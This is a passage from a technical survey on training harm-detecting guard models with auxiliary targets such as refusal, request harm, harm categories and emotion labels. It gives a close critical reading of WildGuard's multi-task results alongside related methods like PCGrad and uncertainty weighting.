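This is lower than s²/n exactly when

d² < s²(1/n + 1/m).

With s² = 1, m = 900 and n = 100, pooling helps when d is below about 0.105. With n = 10,000, the limit drops to about 0.035. The limit is lower with more main labels because there is less noise for the auxiliary target to remove.

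The developer can also give the two averages different weights. The best weight for the request average is (s²/n) / (s²/n + s²/m + d²), with the rest going to the reply average. For m = 900 and s² = 1, the expected squared error changes as follows compared with using the reply ratings alone:

| Offset d | 100 main labels, simple pooling | 100 main labels, best weight | 10,000 main labels, simple pooling | 10,000 main labels, best weight |
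|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90% | −90% | −8% | −8% |
| 0.05 | −70% | −73% | +9% | −3% |
| 0.2 | +234% | −20% | +264% | −0.2% |

With an offset of 0.05, simple pooling greatly improves the estimate when main labels are scarce and slightly worsens it when they are plentiful. The best weight never makes the estimate worse, but calculating it requires knowing d. The weight of the auxiliary loss has a similar role in a neural network, and developers have to find a good value by trying several on held-out data.

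The exact limits do not carry over to neural networks. A detector with separate heads can correct for a constant offset, so it does not matter if refusals are far more common than harmful replies. The equivalent of d is a difference in the features the two targets need. A large network may also learn separate features for each target, and then an unsuitable auxiliary label has little effect.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a closer equivalent for two linear tasks that share a single feature. Their bound on the main task's error contains a term that grows with the angle between the two tasks' ideal weights. Adding auxiliary examples does not remove it, just as adding request ratings does not remove d.

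### Negative transfer

Negative transfer is a fall in performance on one target caused by training on another. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) measures it as the test error with the additional source of data minus the test error without it. If a detector's test error is 10% when trained on the main target alone and 12% when trained with an auxiliary target as well, the negative transfer is two percentage points.

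One way an auxiliary target can harm the main one is by competing for limited capacity. If the shared layers can hold only a few features, those that reduce the auxiliary loss may displace those the main target needs. Wu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on six text-classification tasks, first separately and then jointly, and chose the best size for the shared layer. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1% with joint training. However, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 78.7% on recognising what type of answer a question calls for, and from 91.5% to 89.5% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Most of the other tasks classified text as positive or negative, so the question-type task probably had the least in common with the rest.

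Making the shared layers larger reduces competition between tasks, but it can also remove the benefit of training them together. For linear tasks, Wu and colleagues proved that a shared layer with at least as many dimensions as there are tasks can hold every task's separate solution, so joint training need not transfer anything between them. In their text experiment, the best shared layer had 100 dimensions, while the six separate networks had 1,205 in total. They acknowledge that their setting differs from that of very large networks, so the result isn't a rule for sizing a guard model.

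Two targets can also interfere when they depend on almost the same features but their training texts vary in different ways. Suppose request harm and response harm both depend on how dangerous the topic is and how much practical detail the text contains. Requests vary widely in topic, but most are short and contain little detail. Training on them teaches the shared layers to measure topic accurately but does little to correct errors in how they measure detail. Those errors can change whether the detector classifies a reply as harmful.

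Wu and colleagues trained models on artificial tasks whose ideal weights were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. An auxiliary task improved performance on the main task when the inputs of both varied in the same directions. When the inputs varied in different directions, performance got worse at first and improved only once the auxiliary task had many more examples. To address this, they gave each task a trainable matrix that transforms its inputs before they reach the shared layers. On five language tasks with BERT, an early language model from Google, this raised the average score by 2.35 points over joint training without the matrices.

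Yue, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Safe Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a different safeguard. Each target has a private encoder as well as access to a shared one, and the model combines their outputs as

α × shared + (1 − α) × private,

where training sets α between 0 and 1 for each target. In the safest version, the developer first trains the private encoders alone, which produces ordinary single-task models. The developer then freezes them and trains the shared encoder and the values of α. The model can always fall back on α = 0, so its training loss need not exceed that of the single-task model. The guarantee for new data holds only as the number of examples grows. The design also needs an additional encoder for every target, which would be expensive for a large guard model.

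### Conflicting gradients

Many researchers have looked for the cause of negative transfer in the training steps. The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Each target has its own gradient for the shared parameters, and ordinary joint training adds these gradients together. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that their dot product is negative.

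Suppose a shared encoder has only two parameters, and the main gradient is (2, 1) while the auxiliary gradient is (−4, 1). Their dot product is 2 × (−4) + 1 × 1 = −7, so they conflict. Their sum is (−2, 2), and a gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the summed loss changes each loss by about −0.01 times the dot product of its own gradient with that sum. The main loss therefore rises by about 0.02, since −0.01 × (2 × (−2) + 1 × 2) = +0.02, although the total loss falls by about 0.08.

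The same calculation for other ways of combining the gradients gives these results:

| Update | Combined gradient | Change in main loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target only | (2, 1) | −0.050 | +0.070 |
| Equal weights | (−2, 2) | +0.020 | −0.100 |
| Auxiliary weight of 0.5 | (0, 1.5) | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| PCGrad | (−0.85, 3.81) | −0.021 | −0.072 |
| Only the auxiliary gradient projected | (0.8, 3.4) | −0.050 | −0.002 |

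PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is the method that Yu and colleagues proposed. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each target's loss separately.
2. Take one target's gradient g and compare it with each of the other original gradients in random order.
3. If the dot product of g with another gradient h is negative, replace g with g − (g·h / |h|²)h. This removes the part of g that points against h.
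4. Repeat this for every target, add up the adjusted gradients and update the parameters as usual.

In the example, the main gradient becomes (0.35, 1.41) and the auxiliary gradient becomes (−1.2, 2.4). PCGrad treats the two targets alike, so it removes part of the main gradient too. A developer who cares only about the main target could adjust just the auxiliary gradient, as in the last row. The main loss then falls as fast as it would without the auxiliary target, at least for a very small step.

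Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do damage when one is much larger than the other and the loss curves so sharply that the gradients change a lot within a single step. The step then helps the target with the larger gradient less than that gradient suggests, and harms the other target more. Conflict alone is not harmful in their view, because adding the gradients is the correct way to reduce the total loss. In their experiments, PCGrad improved results on image tasks and raised success on a set of simulated robot tasks by more than 30 percentage points.

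PCGrad has theoretical gaps. For two targets with simple bowl-shaped losses, Yu and colleagues proved that it reaches either the best solution or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite and the updates stop. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear quantity to minimise at each step. It also suggests that, because the random order matters, removing the conflicting part might not always be right.

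### Adjusting the loss weights automatically

Other methods leave the direction of each gradient alone and change the weight of each loss during training. Wu and colleagues summarise one that Kendall, Gal and Cipolla published in 2018, usually known as uncertainty weighting. It gives each target k a trainable number σₖ, which represents the noise in its labels, and minimises

Σₖ (ℓₖ/σₖ² + log σₖ).

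At each step, the program divides each target's loss ℓₖ by σₖ², adds log σₖ, and sums the results over all targets. It then updates the network and the σ values together. A larger σₖ reduces the target's weight, and the logarithm stops σₖ from growing without limit. For a fixed loss, the best value of σₖ² is 2ℓₖ, which gives the target a weight of 1/(2ℓₖ). A main target with a loss of 0.5 would get a weight of 1, and an auxiliary target with a loss of 0.1 would get a weight of 5.

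Uncertainty weighting is useful if the auxiliary labels are the noisy ones. Wu and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels for one of two diseases in a set of chest X-rays. Averaged over ten pairs of diseases, uncertainty weighting beat equal weights by about 0.6 points of AUROC, and their own weighting method beat uncertainty weighting by 0.4. In harm detection, however, the main target may have the noisiest labels, as it did in WildGuard's test set. Uncertainty weighting would then tend to favour the refusal target, even if the developer cares only about harm.

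### Tuned fixed weights as a rival

Two groups questioned in 2022 whether any of these methods improve on ordinary training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several other special methods with a plain, unweighted sum of the losses. The tests covered simulated robot control and image classification, including a dataset with 40 yes/no labels for each photograph of a face. No special method was consistently better than the plain sum. Any advantage either was statistically insignificant or disappeared once the plain sum had standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly because they also reduce overfitting.

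Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into two languages at once. Using fixed weights, they varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90% and recorded the trade-off between the languages. For French with Chinese and French with German, PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods only landed on the same trade-off curve. For French with Romanian, which had only 610,000 training examples against French's 41 million, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 did better on new text than all of these methods, which had settled on nearly equal weights.

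Xin and colleagues also found a likely reason why earlier papers had reported gains. Trying only three learning rates, as is common, caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better only because the baseline had an unlucky set of learning rates. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with fixed task weights, ran at a similar speed and did better on both languages.

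The two papers differ on the remedy. Kurin and colleagues defend equal weights with good regularisation, whereas Xin and colleagues expect different weights to produce different trade-offs. For a detector with a main target, tuning the weights makes more sense, because the developer wants the best trade-off for that target. The search should include setting every auxiliary weight to zero, which gives the single-task detector. Trying every combination of three weights for each of four auxiliary targets takes 81 training runs, so a method that sets the weights automatically could still be worthwhile if it came close to the best of them in one run.

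Methods like PCGrad have a deeper problem: gradient conflict may not determine whether an auxiliary target helps. In the two-parameter example, no way of combining the gradients lowered the main training loss faster than training on the main target alone. When gradients conflict, any benefit of the auxiliary target has to come from better predictions on new data. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) therefore compared single-task and multi-task models when their training losses were equal, using several image datasets and GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks.

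Within a few passes through the training set, joint training had made the models better or worse on new data. In one test, the main task was to classify 25,000 pictures of clothing. Adding another 25,000 correctly labelled pictures as an auxiliary task helped, and adding the same pictures with shuffled labels hurt. Both effects appeared while the training loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value, so they were not caused by conflict between the tasks stopping training too early.

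Mueller and colleagues then paired the same main tasks with different sets of auxiliary tasks. More gradient conflict was associated with worse progress on the training data, but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new data. On this evidence, a developer should not judge whether an auxiliary target will help by whether its gradients conflict with those of the main one. However, these experiments did not include guard models, and fine-tuning a large language model may behave differently.

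## Training on request harm, response harm and refusal together

WildGuard offers the most direct public comparison between a guard model trained on several targets and the same model trained on one. Rao and colleagues built it in 2024 by fine-tuning the language model Mistral-7B to judge whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. They also trained a separate version of the model for each question. The paper gives scores for every version on every test set, so readers can check where the gains came from.

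### The training data

More than half of WildGuard's 86,759 training items are requests without a reply:

| Source | Requests only | Requests with a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic requests | 36,237 | 35,642 |
| Replies designed to be hard to classify | 1,167 | 2,334 |
| Requests from real users | 1,888 | 0 |
| Requests from older annotator-written datasets | 9,491 | 0 |
| Total | 48,783 | 37,976 |

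Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write synthetic requests covering 13 kinds of harm, along with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about striking a match safely. They turned many of these requests into jailbreak attempts. They then sent requests to several language models with an added instruction to comply or to refuse, so the data contain both kinds of reply to the same requests. An early version of the classifier often misjudged replies that complied but included a warning, so they had GPT-4 write more of them.

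Requests without a reply have a label only for request harm, so the multi-task model learns to write "N/A" for response harm and refusal. These items can therefore improve the detection of harmful replies only indirectly, through the shared parameters.

The training labels, like those in the test set, are least reliable for response harm. GPT-4 labelled the synthetic exchanges, and Rao and colleagues had people check 500 items. GPT-4's labels matched the human majority's on 95% of items for refusal, 92% for request harm and only 82% for response harm. The cleaner auxiliary labels could make up for some of the response-harm errors, but probably not many, because GPT-4 produced all three labels.

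### Scores with three targets and with one

The main table and appendix of the WildGuard paper give different single-task scores for some tests, so both appear here. All scores are F1.

| Target and test | Multi-task | Single-task, main table | Single-task, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response harm, four public sets | 82.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Response harm, WildGuard's test | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
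| Refusal, WildGuard's test | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Request harm, five public sets | 86.1 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Request harm, WildGuard's test | 88.9 | 89.2 | 88.2 |

The appendix is probably right about request harm. The single-task scores it lists for the five public sets do average 87.0. For WildGuard's own test, it gives an F1 of 84.2 on jailbreak attempts and 91.6 on plain requests. The overall F1 is a weighted average of these two scores, and each group's weight depends on how many of its requests are harmful and how many the model flags. In the ten other versions listed in the appendix, plain requests have a weight of 53% to 56%. An overall F1 of 88.2 implies a weight of 54%, which is within that range, whereas 89.2 would need 68%.

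According to the appendix, joint training lowered F1 for request harm by 0.9 points on the public sets and raised it by 0.7 on WildGuard's own test. Rao and colleagues write that the multi-task model does better on everything except refusal detection on XSTest. That claim is too strong whichever table is correct, because in each table the single-task model has at least one higher request-harm score.

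Another weakness of the request comparison is that the single-task version receives only the request, while the multi-task version's input also has a place for the reply. The public request sets have no replies, but WildGuard's own test does. If the multi-task model received those replies, it could have used a refusal as a hint that the request was harmful. A filter that screens requests before the monitored model answers them would not have that hint.

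The clearest benefit of the three answers is in screening chats. In a simulated chat, Rao and colleagues used WildGuard to screen both requests and replies for Tulu-2, an open language model. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.4%. This result supports checking both requests and replies, but it doesn't show that joint training makes either check more accurate, because two single-task detectors could have done the same screening.

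### Where the six-point gain comes from

The only large difference in the comparison is on the target that usually matters most, response harm, where the multi-task version leads by six points on the public sets. The gain varies a great deal from set to set, and one of the other versions in the paper points to its likely source:

| Version | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Public average | WildGuard's test |
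|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, all data | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Multi-task, without annotator-written requests | 87.6 | 56.8 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Single-task | 87.2 | 57.5 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 74.8 |

About half of the average gain comes from XSTest, a set of 446 replies to requests that are often harmless but sound dangerous. The multi-task model scores 12.1 points higher there. It also gains 6.7 points on SafeRLHF and 5.9 on BeaverTails, and loses 0.9 on HarmBench.

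The middle row shows an ablation in which Rao and colleagues trained the multi-task model without the 9,491 annotator-written requests. This version scores within 1.1 points of the single-task model on every public set and has the same average. Its training data still included all the refusal labels and more than 39,000 requests without replies, but together these gave it no visible advantage in detecting harmful replies.

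The annotator-written requests make up 11% of the training set and include no replies, yet removing them lowered response F1 more than removing any other source. Response F1 on the public sets fell by 6.0 points without them, compared with 3.8 points without the synthetic jailbreak attempts and their replies.

The auxiliary target most plausibly helped by making more data usable for training. A detector trained only on response harm cannot learn from a request that has no reply. Adding request harm as a target lets it learn from such requests, and one group of them seems to account for the whole gain. This agrees with Baxter's bound, in which the benefit comes from new examples rather than extra labels on the same ones.

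Answer order and training length do not explain the gain as well. The version without annotator-written requests does no better than the single-task version, even though, like the full multi-task model, it gives its verdict on the reply last and can use its earlier answers about the request and the refusal. Longer training is also an unlikely cause, because the version without annotator-written requests had about 1,210 steps, compared with about 590 for the single-task version if that used only the items with replies. The full multi-task model had about 1,360 steps, from two passes through the training set at 128 items per step.

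The reason these particular requests helped is less clear, but their similarity to the tests may be part of it. Most of the annotator-written requests come from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected. BeaverTails took many of its requests from the part of HH-RLHF in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and SafeRLHF shares its requests with BeaverTails. The multi-task model may therefore have done better on these two sets because it had already learned about similar requests. Requests from real users had a similar effect on the request target. They make up only 2% of the training set, but removing them lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which also contains real users' requests.

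The variety of harmless training requests may have mattered more on XSTest, where similarity of source does not explain the gain because the test's requests come from elsewhere. Of the 9,491 annotator-written requests, 7,361 are harmless, and 6,000 of those are ordinary questions from people who wanted help. These may have taught the model to rely less on alarming words. WildGuard's own test shows almost no gain, as one would expect if the extra requests mainly helped with material unlike the synthetic examples.

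The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary label, because the single-task model and the reduced multi-task model differ in several ways, and a benefit from one difference could have cancelled harm from another. Refusal labels might also help only when the annotator-written requests are present. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the added texts would require a control run that adds the labels without adding any texts.

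### How much of the difference could be chance

Small differences on WildGuard's own test mean little, because the test contains few harmful replies. If a detector catches a share p of n harmful replies, the standard error of its recall is √(p(1 − p)/n). *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured WildGuard's recall on this test at 67.4% of 282 harmful replies, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Another sample of the same size could easily have given a recall three points higher or lower.

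The gain in F1 on this test was 0.6 points, and at WildGuard's level of accuracy, catching two or three more harmful replies is enough to produce it. Judging the same replies with both detectors cancels only some of the sampling error. If the multi-task and single-task versions disagreed on 28 of the 282 harmful replies, the difference between their recalls would still have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The half-point loss on refusal detection in XSTest is equally uninformative, since it amounts to about two verdicts out of 449.

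The 12-point gain in response F1 on XSTest is too large to dismiss in this way, although the test set is small. The paper's main text lists 368 harmful replies and 78 harmless ones, while its appendix lists the reverse. The appendix must be right, because about 178 of the replies are refusals, which leaves fewer than 300 that could be harmful. With 78 harmful replies, an F1 of 94.7 corresponds to 8 wrong classifications, and an F1 of 82.6 corresponds to between 24 and 32. Even if the single-task model made only 24 errors, and the multi-task model made none of the same ones, a split as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

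This calculation accounts only for the choice of test examples. Training the same model with a different random seed also changes its scores, and Rao and colleagues report a single score for each version, with no repeated training runs. They chose the learning rate by trying several values but don't mention a separate search for the single-task versions. A poorly tuned baseline can produce an apparent gain, as Xin and colleagues showed for translation models.

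The best available guide to this variation is a set of six multi-task models that Rao and colleagues trained on the same data, each starting from a different language model. Their average F1 for response harm on the public sets ranged from 78.8 to 82.4, with a mean of 80.5, and all six beat the single-task model's 76.4. The researchers selected the highest-scoring version, based on Mistral, as WildGuard. Picking the best of six tends to overstate how good a method is, and they trained single-task versions only from Mistral, so the true gain may be closer to four points than to six. On XSTest, the lowest of the six scored 89.9, compared with 82.6 for the single-task model. On HarmBench, all six scored slightly below the single-task model.

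In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on WildGuard's data and the same three targets. Its average F1 for response harm over five test sets, weighted by size, was 74.7, compared with 78.0 for WildGuard. The data and labels were the same, so the gap must come from the starting model and the training procedure.

Errors in the test labels add further uncertainty. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators, who could see their guard model's verdict and explanation, to re-examine cases in which the model disagreed with the official label. With the corrected labels, the model's F1 for request harm on WildGuard's test rose from 89.2 to 94.2. The increase exaggerates the problem, because the annotators checked only that model's apparent mistakes and may have been persuaded by its explanations. Llama Guard 3 gained only 2.4 points on that test from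 the same corrections. Still, if even a few per cent of the labels are wrong, a one-point difference between two detectors is hard to interpret.

A comparison with MD-Judge suggests that the choice of data matters at least as much as the number of targets. Like WildGuard, this guard model started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but its developers trained it on response harm alone, using their own data. In tests by Rao and colleagues, MD-Judge scored 80.9 on the public sets, 1.5 points below WildGuard, and 76.8 on WildGuard's own test, 1.4 points above WildGuard. A detector with a single target can therefore do about as well as WildGuard when it is trained on suitable examples of replies.

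### What a refusal label adds to a harm label

Refusal is so closely related to harm that the main label may already contain much of the information in a refusal label. Feng and colleagues audited WildGuard's data and found 21,286 replies to harmful requests. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, none of which were labelled "harmful".

The definitions allow a reply to be both a refusal and harmful. Rao and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it helps with some parts of a request and declines others, and the part that helps could be harmful. The perfect separation between refusals and harmful replies probably comes from the labelling, because they instructed GPT-4 to judge whether a reply is harmful only if it is not a refusal.

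For harmful requests in this dataset, the refusal label adds little information about the reply. Replies labelled "refusal" are always harmless, which the response label already records, and replies labelled "compliance" may or may not be harmful. The refusal label adds the most information for harmless requests, where it separates useful answers from unnecessary refusals. Both are usually harmless, so this distinction does little to help a detector find harm.

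This may explain why the refusal labels made no visible difference in the ablation. Another possible reason is that the underlying language model already had the relevant features. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations represent harmfulness and refusal in distinct ways.

The overlap between the labels may also lead a detector to learn to recognise refusals instead of harmless content, since the two coincide in nearly all of its training examples. Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording can change a guard model's verdict on whether a reply is harmful, even in some models that have no refusal output. The problem can therefore arise without an explicit refusal target, and the make-up of the training data is a more likely cause. Nobody has compared matched detectors with and without the target, so it is still unknown whether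 adding it makes this error more or less likely. In principle, the target could help by giving the model a separate place to record refusals, or it could make the detector rely more heavily on refusals when judging harm.

Developers can't always fix the overlap by collecting more examples of the usual kind. Mishra and colleagues ran into this problem when they reproduced Latent Guard, a detector that uses a model's activations to recognise harmful requests. The original recipe combines harmful requests that the model refused with ones it answered. But well-trained models answer almost none of the harmful requests in the standard collections. For 14 of the 15 models, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples, so harm and refusal remained nearly impossible to tell apart. To separate the two targets in a guard model that judges replies, developers would have to deliberately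 find or write replies in which the targets differ.

### Later guard models with the same targets

Several later guard models have adopted WildGuard's targets or its data. *GLiGuard*, for example, added harm categories to WildGuard's training set. The papers on these models mostly investigate other ways to improve a guard model. *GuardReasoner* is the most informative of them, because Liu and colleagues kept the three targets and varied the training data and method. Their results show how differently the three targets can respond to the same change, but they don't measure the value of the auxiliary targets because Liu and colleagues never trained a single-task version.

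Liu and colleagues combined WildGuard's training data with three other datasets, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a step-by-step justification for each correct set of labels, and trained models to write the justification before the answers. In a final stage, they gave the models extra training on examples that they sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The average F1 scores for the model with 8 billion parameters were:

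| Training | Request harm | Response harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's data | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 |
| All four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 |
| All four datasets, with written reasoning | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| The same, plus hard examples | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 |

Adding the three datasets raised F1 for response harm by 5 points but lowered F1 for refusal by 31. A developer who needed all three answers would have rejected the change, even though it improved the main target. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop. It may result from how they handled datasets that were not designed for refusal, since a model can learn the wrong answer if developers fill in missing labels carelessly.

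Part of the gain in response harm comes from training on data similar to the test data. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which share their requests, together supply 64% of the examples behind the average, and the added training data include BeaverTails. The effect also depended on the model. Adding the same three datasets raised response F1 by 5.9 points for the model with 1 billion parameters but lowered it by 7.5 points for the one with 3 billion. This difference has no obvious explanation, which is another reason not to put much weight on a single training run.

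Written reasoning can be seen as a very long auxiliary target. It restored the lost accuracy on refusals and greatly improved detection of request harm. For response harm, it added only 0.3 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.5 at 1 billion, but 12.5 at 3 billion, where adding the datasets had hurt performance. It also lengthened the guard model's average output from 17 tokens to 260, which raised the time per query from 14 to 36 milliseconds.

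MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b*, a Korean guard model from 2026, closely follows WildGuard's format. It labels request harm, response harm and refusal when given a reply, and only request harm when given a request alone. Its developers wanted to reduce false alarms on Korean idioms such as "drug gimbap", the literal name of a popular rice roll. On a Korean translation of WildGuard's test, it scores 91.7 for response harm, compared with 80.8 for WildGuard and 80.0 for a Korean guard model from Kakao that has no refusal output. These gaps are little evidence about the effect of the refusal target, because the models learned from different data and WildGuard's training was not designed for Korean. The model card for *ksafeguard-8b* includes no single-task version for comparison.

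*SLM as Guardian* (2024) describes a small language model that learns both to detect harmful requests and to write safe replies to them. The main target is request harm. Learning to write replies could plausibly improve detection, because the model has to represent what is wrong with a request to respond to it well, which a yes/no label doesn't require. It could also make detection worse, because a reply has far more tokens than a verdict and would dominate an unweighted loss. A developer who adds this task to improve detection would need to reduce its weight, or check that training for fluent replies has not made the verdicts less accurate.

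## Harm categories, severity and emotion as auxiliary targets

Unlike refusal and request harmfulness, which are separate facts about an exchange, harm category and severity describe the harm itself in more detail. A reply labelled "weapons, severe" is harmful by definition. Operators often want these labels so that they can, for example, send self-harm cases to trained staff. Few developers have tested whether training on the labels also makes the yes/no verdict more accurate.

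### What a finer label adds to a yes/no label

Suppose a training set contains ten harmful replies. Five give instructions for making dangerous chemicals and five harass someone. Four of the chemical replies state exact quantities, and none of the harassing ones do. Exact quantities also appear in 10% of harmless replies, mostly recipes.

The yes/no label groups all ten harmful replies together, and four of them contain the cue, compared with about one if quantities were unrelated to harm. Category labels separate out the five chemical replies, and four of those contain it, compared with an expected 0.5. An irrelevant feature would match the first pattern by chance about once in 80 cases and the second about once in 2,200. The category label therefore makes the cue much easier to learn from the same ten replies.

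This advantage shrinks as the data grow, because with thousands of harmful replies the detector can learn the cue from the yes/no label alone. If both kinds of harm have the same cue, there is no advantage, because splitting the harmful replies only leaves fewer examples of that cue for each kind.

A detector can learn irrelevant features as cues for a rare category. Suppose only four training replies concern human trafficking, and the encoder computes 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in a random 10% of replies. By chance, about four of those features would appear in at least three of the four trafficking replies. The category head cannot distinguish them from real cues, and training it may cause the shared layers to represent them more strongly. With 40 trafficking replies, practically no irrelevant feature would appear in at least three-quarters of them.

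### Toxicity subtypes on the same comments

The cleanest early test of finer labels is *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (Kumar and Kumar, 2021), which used a public collection of 1.8 million online comments. Up to ten annotators had marked each comment as toxic or not, along with subtypes such as threat, insult and identity attack. Kumar and Kumar trained two kinds of small neural network to detect toxicity, with and without a second output layer for the subtypes. The subtype labels described the same comments, so the multi-task version had no additional texts to learn from.

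Adding the subtypes raised AUROC from 0.9627 to 0.9653 for a recurrent network (an LSTM), a gain of 0.26 percentage points, and from 0.9614 to 0.9628 for a convolutional network. Both gains are small compared with the effect of changing the pretrained word vectors, which raised the score of a medium-sized single-task LSTM from 0.9546 to 0.9627. The LSTM's gain from the subtypes falls to 0.19 points when measured against the best single-task LSTM, which scored 0.9634. Kumar and Kumar give one score per configuration, so the gain could be partly or wholly due to chance.

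Kumar and Kumar also looked at false alarms on comments that mention an identity group, since a detector may learn to treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of toxicity. For each group, they computed AUROC on a mixture of harmless comments that mention the group and toxic comments that do not. The subtypes improved this score for six of nine groups. Labels for identity attacks could plausibly have this effect, because they separate attacks on a group from mere mentions of it. However, the improvements were clearest for men, Christians and people with mental illness, while the detectors had the most trouble with comments about Black and gay people.

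### Emotion, sentiment and target labels from other datasets

Hate-speech researchers tried auxiliary targets that are less closely related to the main one. Hateful posts tend to express anger and single out a person or group, so a detector that recognises emotions and victims might recognise hate better. The hate-speech datasets had no labels for emotions or victims, so researchers used other collections of posts that did. Their multi-task detectors therefore learned from more texts as well as more labels.

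Awal, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *AngryBERT*, combined hate-speech detection with one dataset of emotions and two that identify the victim. Their model has a shared BERT encoder and gives each task a private recurrent network. A trainable gate mixes the outputs of the two. They also tested MT-DNN, an existing design with the same auxiliary tasks but no private networks. The scores are F1 on three hate-speech datasets:

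| Dataset | BERT, hate speech only | MT-DNN | AngryBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT | 90.34 | 90.31 | 90.71 |
| WZ-LS | 79.95 | 80.18 | 81.25 |
| FOUNTA | 79.79 | 80.72 | 81.08 |

AngryBERT scores 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than BERT. MT-DNN, whose design is closer to BERT's, gains nothing over BERT on DT, 0.2 points on WZ-LS and 0.9 on FOUNTA. Much of AngryBERT's advantage may therefore come from its private networks. Awal and colleagues did not test this by training a version with a private network and no auxiliary tasks.

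MT-DNN's largest gain, on FOUNTA, is the least convincing because the BERT baseline there is weak. A plain LSTM scored 80.22, and even a simple convolutional network slightly beat BERT. On DT, the average score is a poor measure of performance on hate speech because large classes dominate it. Only 1,430 of the 24,783 posts are hateful, while 19,190 are offensive but not hateful.

In *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech*, Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues (2021) tested the auxiliary labels one at a time. They were competing in HASOC, a yearly contest in detecting hateful and offensive posts. They gave BERT a head for each task and weighted the tasks equally. The scores below are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

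| Auxiliary target | 2019 test | 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Sentiment | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Emotion | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| Target of the post | 78.8 | 78.5 |
| All three | 79.9 | 79.5 |

Emotion and target labels helped on the 2019 posts and hurt on the 2021 posts. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the data or the annotation must have changed between the two years. Chance could also explain the difference. The 2021 test has 1,281 posts, and at about 80% accuracy the standard error is 1.1 points, twice the gain from using all three labels. The models' training settings also differed, with the baseline's learning rate about ten times that of the models with one auxiliary target.

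The 2019 gain of 2.2 points is larger, but Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues chose their emotion dataset by its score on that same test. Of the six datasets they tried, two lowered F1, three changed it by less than 0.2 points, and only CrowdFlower raised it by a full point. They suspect that CrowdFlower helped because it is large and because "hate" is one of its emotion labels. If so, the useful part of the emotion target may have been a noisier version of the main target.

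On the 2021 test, the model trained on all three targets caught 91.7% of hateful and offensive posts, compared with 88.6% for the baseline, while precision fell from 82.0% to 81.2%. Lowering the baseline's threshold might have produced the same gain in recall and loss of precision.

A later result fits the idea that auxiliary targets help most when main labels are scarce. In *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection using an Emotion-aware Shared Encoder*, Mnassri, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2023) split DT into two yes/no tasks and added an emotion head trained on about 49,000 Reddit comments. On the hate speech task, which had 5,593 posts, macro F1 rose from 88.7 to 91.5. On the offensive language task, which had 23,353 posts, it rose only from 94.8 to 94.9, though the higher starting score left less room for improvement.

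The hate-speech task was also easier than it sounds, because Mnassri and colleagues compared hateful posts only with ordinary ones and left out merely offensive posts, which are the hardest to tell from hate. An ensemble of two single-task models scored 92.9, higher than the multi-task model, though it takes more compute to run.

### One head per annotator

Most datasets reduce several people's judgements to one label. In the toxicity data, a comment that five of ten annotators called toxic received the same label as one that all ten called toxic. The individual judgements can serve as auxiliary targets without anyone having to collect new texts.

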